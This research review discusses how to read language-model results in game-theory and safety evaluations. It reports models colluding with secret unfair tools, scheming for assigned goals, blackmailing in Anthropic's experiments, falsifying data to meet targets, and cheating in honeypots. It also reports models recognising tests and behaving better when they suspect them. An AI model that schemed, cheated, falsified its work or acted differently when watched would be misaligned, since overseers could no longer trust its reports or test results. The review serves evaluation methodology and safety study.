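Training for reasoning may also matter when a model writes no reasoning. In the tests without written reasoning in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B and two other models not trained for reasoning cooperated almost 100 percent of the time, however much history they could see. The reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when it could see one past round, but only 25 percent when it could see 80. One model is too few to show that its training caused the difference.

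### Familiar games and familiar words

Models are trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma, so they may be repeating what players usually do in it. If so, they should play worse when the moves are renamed, and they should make the same choices even when the payoffs change.

Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In the prisoner's dilemma, they renamed the moves "stag" and "hare", replaced the payoffs with those of a stag hunt, or made both changes. In rock-paper-scissors, they reversed which move beats which, tripled the stakes when rock meets paper, or made both changes. The players included several versions of Claude, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large.

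New names made little difference to the stronger models, but Mistral Large became less consistent and slower to adapt to its opponent. Changing the payoffs caused more problems. In the stag hunt, many models coordinated on the better outcome, but Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 often didn't.

The successes in the stag hunt are only limited evidence that models respond to payoffs. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and Llama had already cooperated with copies of themselves in every round of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so they could have done well in the stag hunt without noticing the new payoffs. Claude 3.7 cooperated this consistently with extended reasoning on or off, so reasoning doesn't always lead to defection. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 tended to defect in the ordinary game and remained cautious in the stag hunt. Their caution could be a habit, but it is also the best response to a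 cautious partner.

Rock-paper-scissors gives a sharper test because the equilibrium changes. Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. With the tripled stakes, the average payoffs are:

- Rock: s − 3p
- Paper: 3r − s
- Scissors: p − r

In equilibrium all three expected payoffs are zero, which gives r = p = 1/5 and s = 3/5. Players should therefore choose scissors 60 percent of the time, although the larger prize is for paper. Many models kept playing each move about a third of the time, as in the ordinary game, which is evidence that they were relying on the familiar version. Georgousis and colleagues also cite these models' near-zero scores, but those aren't evidence of this, because two copies of the same model average zero in this game however they play.

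Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that names had a much stronger effect. They removed the title and the description of the equilibrium from the prisoner's dilemma, then rescaled the payoffs, and finally renamed the moves "Circle" and "Square". The table shows how often one of the two players cooperated when answering in one word.

| Model | Original prompt | No title | Rescaled payoffs | Circle and Square |
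|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 51% | 100% | 72% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 89% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the moves were called Cooperate and Defect. With neutral names, they still did not defect consistently, so the labels were not the only reason they played poorly. In 48 random games with neutral names, Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42 percent of games and Llama-3-70B in none.

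Georgousis and colleagues may have found a smaller effect because "stag" and "hare" are also well-known names for a cooperative move and a safe one. They also tested different models. The names of the moves cannot explain every case, since Claude Sonnet 4 and other recent models cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when the moves were called L and R.

### Quizzes on the rules

*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) describes a quiz to test models' comprehension of a game. The questions cover the rules (such as the lowest payoff in a round), the history (such as what a player did in round 5) and running totals. The researchers asked these questions in every round while the models played three 100-round games against an opponent who moved at random.

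*Indirect tipping* (2026) reports a similar quiz of four models, with 100 tests each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question | Phi | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest payoff | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Payoff for a given pair of moves | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Move in a given round | 98 | 95 | 100 | 95 |
| Number of times a player chose a move | 97 | 76 | 93 | 68 |
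| A player's total points | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 |

Apart from Llama's trouble with payoffs, the models rarely got the rules wrong, but some made mistakes counting what had happened in earlier rounds. Misunderstanding is therefore a better explanation for odd play late in a long game than for odd play in a single round.

Huynh and colleagues asked models which choice is better, which none of these questions covers. A player who contributes 2 units in every round and reaches the target keeps 20. A player who contributes nothing and misses the target keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is 36 at a 10 percent risk of disaster and 4 at a 90 percent risk. Contributing is therefore the better strategy when the risk is above 50 percent. Several models ranked the two strategies correctly and changed their ranking with the risk, yet contributed about the same amount at every risk level.

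That makes misunderstanding unlikely for those models, but they may have weighed the payoffs and preferred to contribute, or they may never have compared the payoffs while playing. Huynh and colleagues asked the questions in separate conversations, so the answers could not affect the game. Putting a model's own answer into its next prompt would help distinguish these explanations. If its contributions then rose and fell with the risk, it probably had not been comparing the payoffs before.

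### Changing a model from the inside

A model may contain several tendencies that compete to decide its move. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, looked for them in three small open models by altering their activations, the numbers a model computes on the way from prompt to answer. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks these down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Chojnacki then added one feature at a time:

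x′ = x + ωd

Here x is the original activation, d is the feature's direction, and ω sets how strongly to add d, or subtract it if ω is negative. The models chose a move in the fourth round of a prisoner's dilemma after each of the 64 possible histories of the first three rounds.

Gemma-2B defected 22 percent of the time on average when a feature that responds to "sacrifice" was added, and 69 percent when it was subtracted. For a feature about good and bad faith in Llama 3 8B, the rates were 47 and 75 percent. The paper's summary presents this 28-point gap as the drop in defection, but Llama defected about 70 percent of the time without any change, so adding the feature lowered defection by about 23 points. A "trust" feature made almost no difference (47 and 50 percent).

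These results show that the features can influence a move, but not that a sense of sacrifice or good faith normally decides it. Chojnacki tried 2,339 features in Gemma-2B alone, and a feature about the environment also had a large effect. To identify a cause, an experimenter would need to show that a feature changes with the payoffs in ordinary play, and that removing the feature stops the model from responding to them.

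Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for competing tendencies in ordinary processing. They estimated which move Llama-3-8B would choose if it stopped at each of its 32 layers. The model leaned towards defecting for about the first three quarters of the layers. Its probability of cooperating then rose to 95 percent before ending at 39 percent. When the moves were named Circle and Square, this late swing disappeared. Fixing one component of the activations at a single layer moved the final probability of cooperating anywhere from 0 to 92.5 percent.

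The researchers call the swing a cooperative override and argue that it suppresses equilibrium play. It was even stronger in the base model, where nothing corrected it at the end, so instruction training did not create it. But the swing is a poor guide to what the models did. When the researchers removed the game's title, Llama-3-8B cooperated far more often, while the pattern across its layers stayed much the same. They also report that the final probabilities match how three models played after reasoning step by step, but Llama-3-70B, which had the highest probability of cooperating at 82 percent, almost always defected after reasoning. The probabilities fit the one-word answers better, which makes sense because the researchers measured them before the models reasoned. The component is also uncertain, since repeating the search on new prompts produced a nearly unrelated one that had little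 effect when held fixed.

### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a model's prompt clearly tells it to maximise its own points, but it keeps cooperating when a selfish player should not. Three changes to the experiment would help show why.

| Possible cause | Neutral names for the moves | Room to reason first | Question about which move earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| It prefers to cooperate | Still cooperates | Still cooperates | Correct |
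| It answers without comparing payoffs | Still cooperates | Follows the payoffs | Correct if it reasons |
| It has a habit tied to certain words | Cooperates less reliably | May follow the payoffs | Correct |
| It misunderstands the game | Still cooperates | May improve | Wrong |

Llama-3-70B fits the third row best, because both neutral names and reasoning stopped it from cooperating. Claude Fable 5 fits the first row, at least when it knowingly gave up points to warn another agent of a hidden danger. GPT-4o could fit either of the first two rows, since Lu and colleagues did not let it reason. In safety tests, another possible explanation is that the model suspects it is being tested.

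A habit tied to particular words can also make a model oversensitive, because a new name or story may trigger a different habit. Such a habit doesn't explain why Grok 4.20's cooperation rose and fell with the size of the penalties while the wording stayed the same. If unfamiliar fractions caused this, writing a penalty of 0.02 dollars as 2 cents should change how the model plays, even though the amount is the same.

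## What does it show when an incentive to misbehave changes nothing?

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a goal that cheating would serve, leaves an easy way to cheat, and finds that the model doesn't cheat. The tempting conclusion is that the model had a reason to misbehave and resisted it, so it is safe. But a model that would misbehave elsewhere can also produce a clean result:

- It may not have taken up the incentive, because it misread the payoffs or never compared them.
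- It may have lacked the skill. Most of the models in Secret Hitler played the fascist badly, for example, whether or not they were willing to deceive.
- The payoff may have been too small to outweigh another preference. GPT-4o's unchanging cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fits a sense of guilt that a larger temptation would have overcome.
- It may misbehave only rarely, and the evaluator may have stopped after too few runs.
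- It may have suspected a test and behaved well for that reason.

The evaluator may also have measured the wrong behavior. GPT-5.4 agents with competing goals deceived less than those with aligned goals, but they had become more secretive.

### How much is a clean result worth?

Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a bad disposition. To keep the example simple, assume that a bad model always misbehaves if it takes up the incentive and never does otherwise, and that a good model never misbehaves. If the chance of uptake is u, a bad model passes the test with probability 1 − u. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is bad after a clean result is

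0.2(1 − u) / (0.2(1 − u) + 0.8)

| Chance of uptake | Chance that a bad model passes | Chance that the model is bad after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 18.4% |

When an incentive to misbehave doesn't change a model's behavior, the result is strong evidence of a good disposition if the model adopts its assigned incentives 90 percent of the time, but very weak evidence if it does so only 10 percent of the time.

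Repeating the test helps only if uptake varies from run to run. If a bad model has an independent 10 percent chance of taking up the incentive on each run, 50 clean runs reduce the probability that the model is bad to about 0.1 percent. If the prompt confuses the model in the same way every time, that probability is still 18.4 percent after 50 clean runs. This kind of confusion is quite possible, since Qwen3 235B seems to have connected "selfish" to the wrong move at every scale of the rescaled prisoner's dilemma.

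Rare behaviour is a separate problem. A model that misbehaves with probability r in each run will produce n clean runs in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model misbehaves in none of 50 runs, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its rate of misbehavior is about 5.8 percent. An evaluator needs 299 clean runs to get the limit below 1 percent and about 3,000 to get it below 0.1 percent. Even rates this low matter for a model that millions of people will use.

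### Did the model take up the incentive?

An evaluator can use manipulation checks to find out whether the model understood the incentive. The simplest is to quiz the model, in a separate conversation, on what it earns from each choice and which choice earns more. If it answers wrongly, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of restraint. A right answer is less conclusive, because a model can know which choice earns more and not act on it, as several did in Huynh and colleagues' disaster game.

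Evaluators should quiz the model about the payoffs, not about how motivated it feels. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of Mistral 7B with prompts that appealed to money, guilt or competition. An appeal to guilt raised the model's average rating of its own motivation before the task from 81.0 to 89.8, but its performance score stayed at 5.1. A promise of money raised the rating to 85.0, but performance fell slightly. An evaluator who relied on the ratings would have thought that these incentives improved performance.

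A better check is whether the same incentive changes a harmless choice. An evaluator who offers a model 10 points for cheating can also offer it 10 points for taking the left of two equally good routes. A model that ignores the points when choosing a route probably wasn't resisting them when it declined to cheat. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) introduces "litmus tests", which score how a model chooses between conflicting objectives in simple economic tasks. Similar tasks could supply the harmless choices.

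Some models barely react to stated payoffs. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, had two copies of a model divide 100 tokens in proportion to how highly each claimed to value them. A player that misstated its value lost 0, 80 or 250 points. The 250-point penalty is larger than everything the players are dividing, so a player can't gain by lying. The five reasoning models lied less as the penalty grew. The penalty's effect on Llama, the only model tested that didn't reason first, was 7 to 18 times smaller. If a penalty this large barely affects Llama's lying, a small reward for lying probably wouldn't affect it much either, so an evaluator would learn little from seeing no change.

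Evaluators can also raise the reward for misbehaving in steps, relative to the alternative rather than by rescaling every payoff. If a model behaves well at first and then begins to misbehave as the reward grows, it is responding to the incentive, and the evaluator has learned roughly how large a reward outweighs the model's other preferences. If nothing changes at any step, the model may have a firm preference or may be ignoring the payoff, and evaluators need the other checks to tell which.

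### The price of sparing an animal

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these checks in one simulation. A model directs two tractors that carry corn to a barn. When something blocks the route, the tractor stops and the model can drive over the obstacle using no extra fuel, swerve around it, usually for 2 units of fuel, or leave the pasture for more. A fresh copy of the model makes each decision, with no memory of earlier ones. The standard prompt lists three scoring criteria for the crew: crops delivered, teamwork and "morality", which it leaves undefined. It doesn't mention animals, though 18 wander in the pasture.

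Rocks and hay bales serve as controls. Driving over a rock wastes 10 fuel and dents the tractor, while driving over a hay bale does no damage, and the bale isn't alive. The table gives the percentage of encounters in which each model drove over the obstacle. For the last column, the researchers removed morality from the prompt.

| Model | Hay bales | Animals | Animals, no mention of morality |
|---|---|---|---|
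| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70 | 0.4 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0.9 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92 | 2.4 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95 | 4.5 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97 | 5.4 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 17.8 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 38.7 | 100 |
| Mistral Small | 100 | 88.8 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

No model hit more than 1 percent of the rocks, so all nine could steer and could respond to a stated penalty. This rules out lack of skill and gross misunderstanding, which most of the game experiments can't do. The hay bales show that most of the merciful models weren't just avoiding everything in their way. Sol was the exception, and in its messages to the other driver, it gave avoiding damage as the reason for sparing bales.

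If the researchers had run only the standard prompt, Terra would have looked like a model that doesn't kill animals to save fuel. Without the word "morality" in the prompt, it killed every animal it met. Its good behaviour was real but depended on an instruction that the prompt for an ordinary farming job might well leave out. Even with morality in the prompt, switching off reasoning raised Haiku's kill rate from 4.5 to 94.3 percent and GPT-5-mini's from 5.4 to 60.9 percent.

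Brazilek and colleagues then raised the fuel penalty for swerving in steps from 1 to 8 units for six of the models. They stopped there because above 10, hitting a rock would use less fuel than swerving, and the rocks would no longer work as a check. Sonnet 5 responded most clearly, killing 17 percent of animals at the lowest penalty and 38.7 percent at the highest. Terra's kill rate rose by about 4 percentage points, so it still spared about 95 percent. The rates for Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini ended higher than they began but didn't rise steadily, and GPT-5-mini's rate didn't change.

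The researchers also calculated elasticities, meaning the percentage change in the share of animals killed when the price rises by 1 percent. These ranged from 0.09 to 1.69, and four of the six were statistically significant. Sonnet's was about 0.5, and its kill rate roughly doubled when the price quadrupled from 2 to 8. Terra's was the highest, but mostly because it started from only 3 kills in 712 encounters.

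Sonnet's curve is good evidence that it weighed fuel against the animals. GPT-5-mini's flat line is harder to interpret. It could reflect a firm preference for sparing animals or indifference to a few units of fuel, and the researchers note that the experiment couldn't detect changes of less than about 5 points. Each tractor also carried enough fuel to finish the harvest without hitting anything, and the crew's score depended on crops. Terra harvested the most of its own crops while sparing nearly every animal, so it gave up little by sparing them. Even the largest fuel saving was therefore a fairly weak temptation to hit animals.

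About 22 percent of swerves used no extra fuel, and some models killed animals even when such a swerve was available. GPT-4o mini spared only 2 of the 164 animals it met. If about 22 percent of those encounters offered such a swerve, it killed at least 34 animals that it could have spared without using extra fuel. By the same reasoning, Mistral Small killed at least 19. Saving fuel can't explain those deaths. Brazilek and colleagues read the models' messages as nonchalant rather than cruel.

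The July version of the prompt still contained four bullet points about steering, left over from an earlier design. The bullet points never mention animals, but when the researchers deleted them, Sonnet's kill rate fell from 17.8 to about 3 percent and Gemini's from 38.7 to about 4 percent. Restoring any one of the four had little effect on Gemini, and adding filler text of the same length had none. An evaluator who started with the shorter prompt would have reported that both models killed few animals. GPT-4o mini killed at least 98 percent of animals with either prompt.

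Counting every encounter can also make a result of zero kills look stronger than it is. An animal that a model spares stays in the pasture and may block the tractor again, and these repeats made up 70 percent of Terra's encounters. If only the first encounter with each animal counts, Terra made 0 kills in 217 encounters. By the formula above, that is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4 percent, and the limit should be higher because the encounters come from only 30 separate games.

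Missing answers can also look like good behaviour if an evaluation counts only explicit choices to do harm. Claude Opus 5 gave no answer in 26.5 percent of its animal encounters, apparently because of a content filter, so the researchers excluded the model.

Even a clean result from a careful test may apply to only one kind of task. Four of the nine models had also taken another animal welfare test, in which the model books trips for travellers, by a team that included Brazilek and Tidmarsh. The model that ranked lowest on one test ranked highest on the other. Zaman and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They ranked six models by how often they manipulated others in each of five tasks, and the average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, close to zero. In a sixth task, models sorted a user's email under a hidden instruction that discouraged passing on messages about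 a certain topic. Claude almost never held those messages back, even with explicit permission, but in debates, sales and committee work it manipulated others about as much as the average model.

### Can models tell that it is a test?

Recent models can often tell evaluations from real use, at least when someone asks them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a real need. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

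Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it covers, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activations, even though nobody had asked the model. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that models from Chinese developers went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

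Recognising a test matters for a clean result only if it changes what the model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found little change in behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

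HarvestBench points to a more specific answer. Brazilek and colleagues told two models that they were being evaluated and that their actions were being recorded. In another version, they told the models that the treatment of animals would be scored. The table gives the percentage of animals killed.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.0 | 7.5 |
| Mentions an evaluation | 10.1 | 5.8 |
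| Says that animals count towards the score | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Haiku's small drop in killing after the general warning could be chance, but Sonnet's was statistically significant. Naming the animals almost eliminated killing in both. So a model that guesses the game is a test may still kill animals if it doesn't also guess what the test is about. In one case, DeepSeek reasoned that "it's a game, and the goal is to deliver crops", and treated that as a reason killing an animal was acceptable.

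Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a similar pattern at OpenAI. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct objective changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one changed the rate in the opposite direction. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A model that recognizes a test can therefore look less safe than it is.

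A strong incentive to misbehave may itself reveal what the evaluation is testing. A model that finds an unguarded answer key and a huge reward for a high score can infer that the evaluator is checking whether it cheats. Raising the payoff in steps could then produce better behaviour at the highest payoffs only because the model recognises the test.

The newest evidence suggests that some models act on a general warning. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a task that offers an obvious chance to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour cut the share of runs with cheating from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57 and 53 percent). The chance of seeing no cheating in ten runs is only 1.6 percent when the cheating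 rate is 34 percent, but 48 percent when the rate is 7 percent.

That result comes from one environment, and peralice calls the work tentative, but a second result suggests the same thing. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the honeypots in a larger benchmark, yet it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task. By peralice's account, it lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Claude Opus 5.5, and has improved mainly on tests that are easy to recognise as tests.

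Suspicion makes a clean result less informative, just as poor uptake does. Suppose, in the earlier example with 90 percent uptake, that half of the bad models that take up the incentive also suspect a test and behave well because of it. A bad model then passes 55 percent of the time, and the probability that a model with a clean result is bad rises from 2.4 to 12.1 percent.

Developers rarely publish the figure needed for that correction. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 links the model's internal awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the report gives little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition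 Drift in Language Models* describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

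## What does it show when an incentive produces misbehaviour?

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a reason to cheat, and the model cheats. At least three explanations would fit that result:

- *Obedience.* The model followed an instruction that the prompt implied. If a prompt demands a target and leaves only a dishonest way to reach it, the model may take dishonesty to be part of the job.
- *A cue.* The model reacted to a phrase, or a detail of the story, that made the bad act look like the expected next step.
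- *A disposition.* The model tends to misbehave when misbehaving pays, and the incentive brought this out.

Changing the goal helps to tell these explanations apart. For example, a model might be required to write an accurate report but assigned the goal of staying in service, which a false report would help it do. The reverse goal would be to hand the work over to a successor, which a false report wouldn't help it do. The table shows what each explanation predicts about the false reports.

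| Explanation | Goal removed | Goal reversed | Same goal in other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | They stop | They stop, and the model works on the handover | They continue if the words still imply them |
| A cue | They continue if the cue is elsewhere in the prompt | They continue if the cue is still there | They may become much more or less common |
| A disposition | They become rare, unless the model wants to stay in service anyway | The same as with no goal | They continue |

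An obedient model and a model that cheats for the reward should behave much the same in all three columns. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to keep the reward but remove the implied permission to cheat, for example by adding that an honest report is acceptable even if it leads to replacement. The obedient model should then stop cheating, while the other should continue because the reward is still there.

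### How much is a positive result worth?

Take the same starting point as for clean results, a 20 percent chance that the model has a bad disposition. Suppose a badly disposed model misbehaves in the test 90 percent of the time, and other models do so with probability f. After one run with misbehaviour, the probability that the model is badly disposed is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8f)

| How often other models misbehave (f) | Chance that the model is badly disposed |
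|---|---|
| 5% | 82% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 80% | 22% |

Suppose the prompt makes 80 percent of ordinary models misbehave, and 90 percent of badly disposed ones. Misbehaviour then raises the estimated probability that a model is badly disposed only from 20 to 22 percent. Good behaviour is also weak evidence, since it lowers the estimate only from 20 to 11 percent.

Nobody has a set of models known to be well disposed, so evaluators can't measure f directly. They have to estimate it from how models behave when the suspected cause is missing, which is why comparison conditions matter so much.

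### Immoral moves without an assigned goal

Backmann and colleagues gave their nine models no explicit goal. Each model ran a business and played a repeated prisoner's dilemma or public goods game in which the selfish move was also morally wrong. Depending on the story, that move was misreporting earnings to a business partner, violating users' privacy, or making a household cleaner in a way that harms the environment.

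In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, two companies decide whether to train their models on private data. In a month with 100 new users, each company gets 50 if both respect privacy. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, a scandal shrinks the market and each gets 30. A company therefore gains 25 more users by violating privacy if its rival respects it, and 5 more if its rival doesn't.

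The researchers also ran both games without a moral story, a comparison that many such studies lack. The table shows cooperation rates for six of the models, in percent.

| Model | Neutral game | With a moral story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0 | 7.9 |

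The moral story made all nine models more cooperative than they were in the neutral games, so the fact that Claude made the immoral choice about 44 percent of the time doesn't show that payoffs had corrupted it. Some of the remaining defections were retaliation. Half of the set-ups paired the model with a partner who always defected, and Claude's moves matched its partner's previous move about 76 percent of the time. It is at least debatable whether it is immoral to stop honouring a contract that the other side keeps breaking.

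Qwen3 is the best candidate for a model that follows payoffs without being told to. But it may still be following instructions, because a prompt that gives it the role of chief executive and counts the profit from each user already implies that profit is the goal.

All nine models cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and less when low earnings could end the simulation early. Most models were most cooperative when defecting would hurt a business partner and least cooperative when it would hurt users' privacy, perhaps because the privacy story cast the other player as a competitor. Paraphrasing the prompt while keeping the roles and story the same changed the cooperation score by only 1.8 percentage points on average, in a test of two models in two of the 32 set-ups. The story therefore affected cooperation more than the exact wording did in the cases tested.

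### An unfair advantage in six descriptions

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) found much larger effects of wording in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. They offered 12 models a secret tool in two four-player games, one about bluffing at cards and one about harvesting apples. One tool was a private channel to a partner of the model's choice, and the other gave both partners secret hints. In the basic offer, they told the models that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The models faced no penalty for refusing it.

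Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. Zeng and Rudzicz then described the same tools in five other ways and, separately, removed the instruction to maximise survival and points. The table gives acceptance rates for five models, with the private channel first and the hints second.

| Model | Basic offer (%) | No instruction to maximise (%) | Neutral wording (%) | Ethical concerns raised (%) |
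|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100, 100 | 100, 14 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100, 100 | 68, 24 | 100, 100 | 3, 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100, 98 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 0, 16 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 58, 90 | 0, 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 100, 49 | 0, 0 |

Raising ethical concerns had the largest effect. It reduced acceptance to between 0 and 16 percent in all the larger models, although three small ones still accepted more than half the time. When neutral wording presented the tool as private and exclusive but left out the unfairness, both models that had refused the basic offer often accepted. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral offer.

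Other changes mattered less. Most models gave the same answer when the offer no longer came from the game's designer, or when only the label "unfair" was removed. Qwen2.5-7B, however, accepted the channel every time in the basic offer but only 19 percent of the time without the label. It was presumably reacting to some cue in the text, since a preference for unfair advantages wouldn't produce that drop.

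Removing the instruction to maximise is the closest this study comes to removing the goal. It changed nothing for the eight open models, which suggests they weren't simply obeying that instruction, though the scoring system still implies that points are good. For GPT-4.1, it cut acceptance of the hints from 100 to 14 percent but left acceptance of the channel at 100 percent, so one explanation can't cover both tools, even within the same model.

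Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer throughout. That seems too strict for the neutral offer, because a player in a bluffing game could reasonably think a private channel was part of the rules. The basic offer gives better evidence because the prompt names the harm. But interpreting a refusal also requires a comparison. When the researchers offered fair tools open to every player, Qwen2.5-72B always accepted them, which suggests that it did object to the unfairness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused even the fair tools, so its refusal of the unfair ones may have had nothing to do with fairness.

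The tools did damage in the games Zeng and Rudzicz ran with four small models. Partners with a private channel challenged a bluff 31 percent of the time, down from 98 percent, and their scores roughly tripled.

### With and without a conflicting goal

The best-known positive results are the blackmail cases that Aengus Lynch and colleagues reported from Anthropic's 2025 experiments. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out that, according to the experiments' own supplementary material, the blackmail scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. This means that f, as used in the example above, could have been high.

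Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an assigned goal on a larger scale, though with other models, in *SchemeArena*. They wrote 400 scenarios in which a model has an ordinary task that it can finish honestly. In some versions, the prompt also assigns a long-term goal that conflicts with the task, such as making the model hard to replace. They counted a run as scheming if the model covertly pursued a misaligned goal.

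Without a long-term goal, the models schemed in 22 to 32 percent of runs. Assigning one raised the rate to 74 percent for OpenAI's o1, 76 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 79 and 81 percent for two sizes of Qwen3. Pressure alone, such as a threat of replacement, added only 2 to 8 percentage points. The assigned goal was evidently the main cause, but we would expect that whether the models were obeying the prompt or were disposed to scheme.

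Obedience is the better explanation here. The goal is in the model's instructions, and pursuing it already meets half of the definition of scheming. Ruan and colleagues also chose their scenarios in a way that favours a high rate of scheming, because they kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in it when given both the goal and a hint about how to pursue it.

The 22 to 32 percent rate without a goal is harder to explain by obedience, but some of it may be error. A language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the runs, and Ruan and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones. Its accuracy and its precision (the share of flagged runs that people also called scheming) were both 83.03 percent, and it missed no scheming run. Those figures can all be true only if the judge flagged every run in the comparison, including the 17 percent that people considered innocent. The comparison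 therefore doesn't show how well the judge recognises good behaviour.

*Understanding when and why agents scheme*, by Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, varied the prompt, tools, stakes and oversight in four realistic settings. Elstner reports that without encouragement, the rate of scheming was near zero for every model except Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed 3 percent of the time in one setting. Prompt passages that the researchers wrote to encourage goal-seeking could raise the rate a lot, but passages from real products rarely did.

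### Ordered to hit a target, or only rewarded for it

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating obedience from a disposition to misbehave. It contains 40 workplace tasks in which a model can hit a performance target only by breaking a rule, usually by falsifying data. Each task has two versions with the same files, tools and rules. One orders the model to achieve the outcome, while the other only mentions that the outcome would be rewarded, for example that a pass from a checking script gives a paper a good chance of acceptance.

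Their 12 models are newer than those in SchemeArena, though several now have successors. The table gives the percentage of runs with deliberate violations for five of the 12. The last column combines both versions of the tasks for an earlier model in the same family.

| Model | Ordered | Only rewarded | Combined | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 21.2 | 6.3 |
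| Kimi K2.6 | 37.5 | 30.0 | 33.8 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.5 | 45.0 | 43.8 | 55.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.2 | 56.4 | 62.8 | 40.0 |

Newer models are not reliably better. Five of the nine families in the comparison improved and four got worse, with clear increases in misbehaviour for Grok and GPT.

Across all 12 models, in 109 of the 159 pairs of runs (69 percent) where the model broke a rule under orders, it also broke one when the prompt only mentioned the reward. In another 30 pairs, it broke a rule only in the version without the order. This is fairly strong evidence that the models were not simply obeying an order, especially since the instructions also told them to respect the rules. But the version without the order still names the target, so a model could take it as a request. Only a version with no target would show how often these models falsify data without such a cue.

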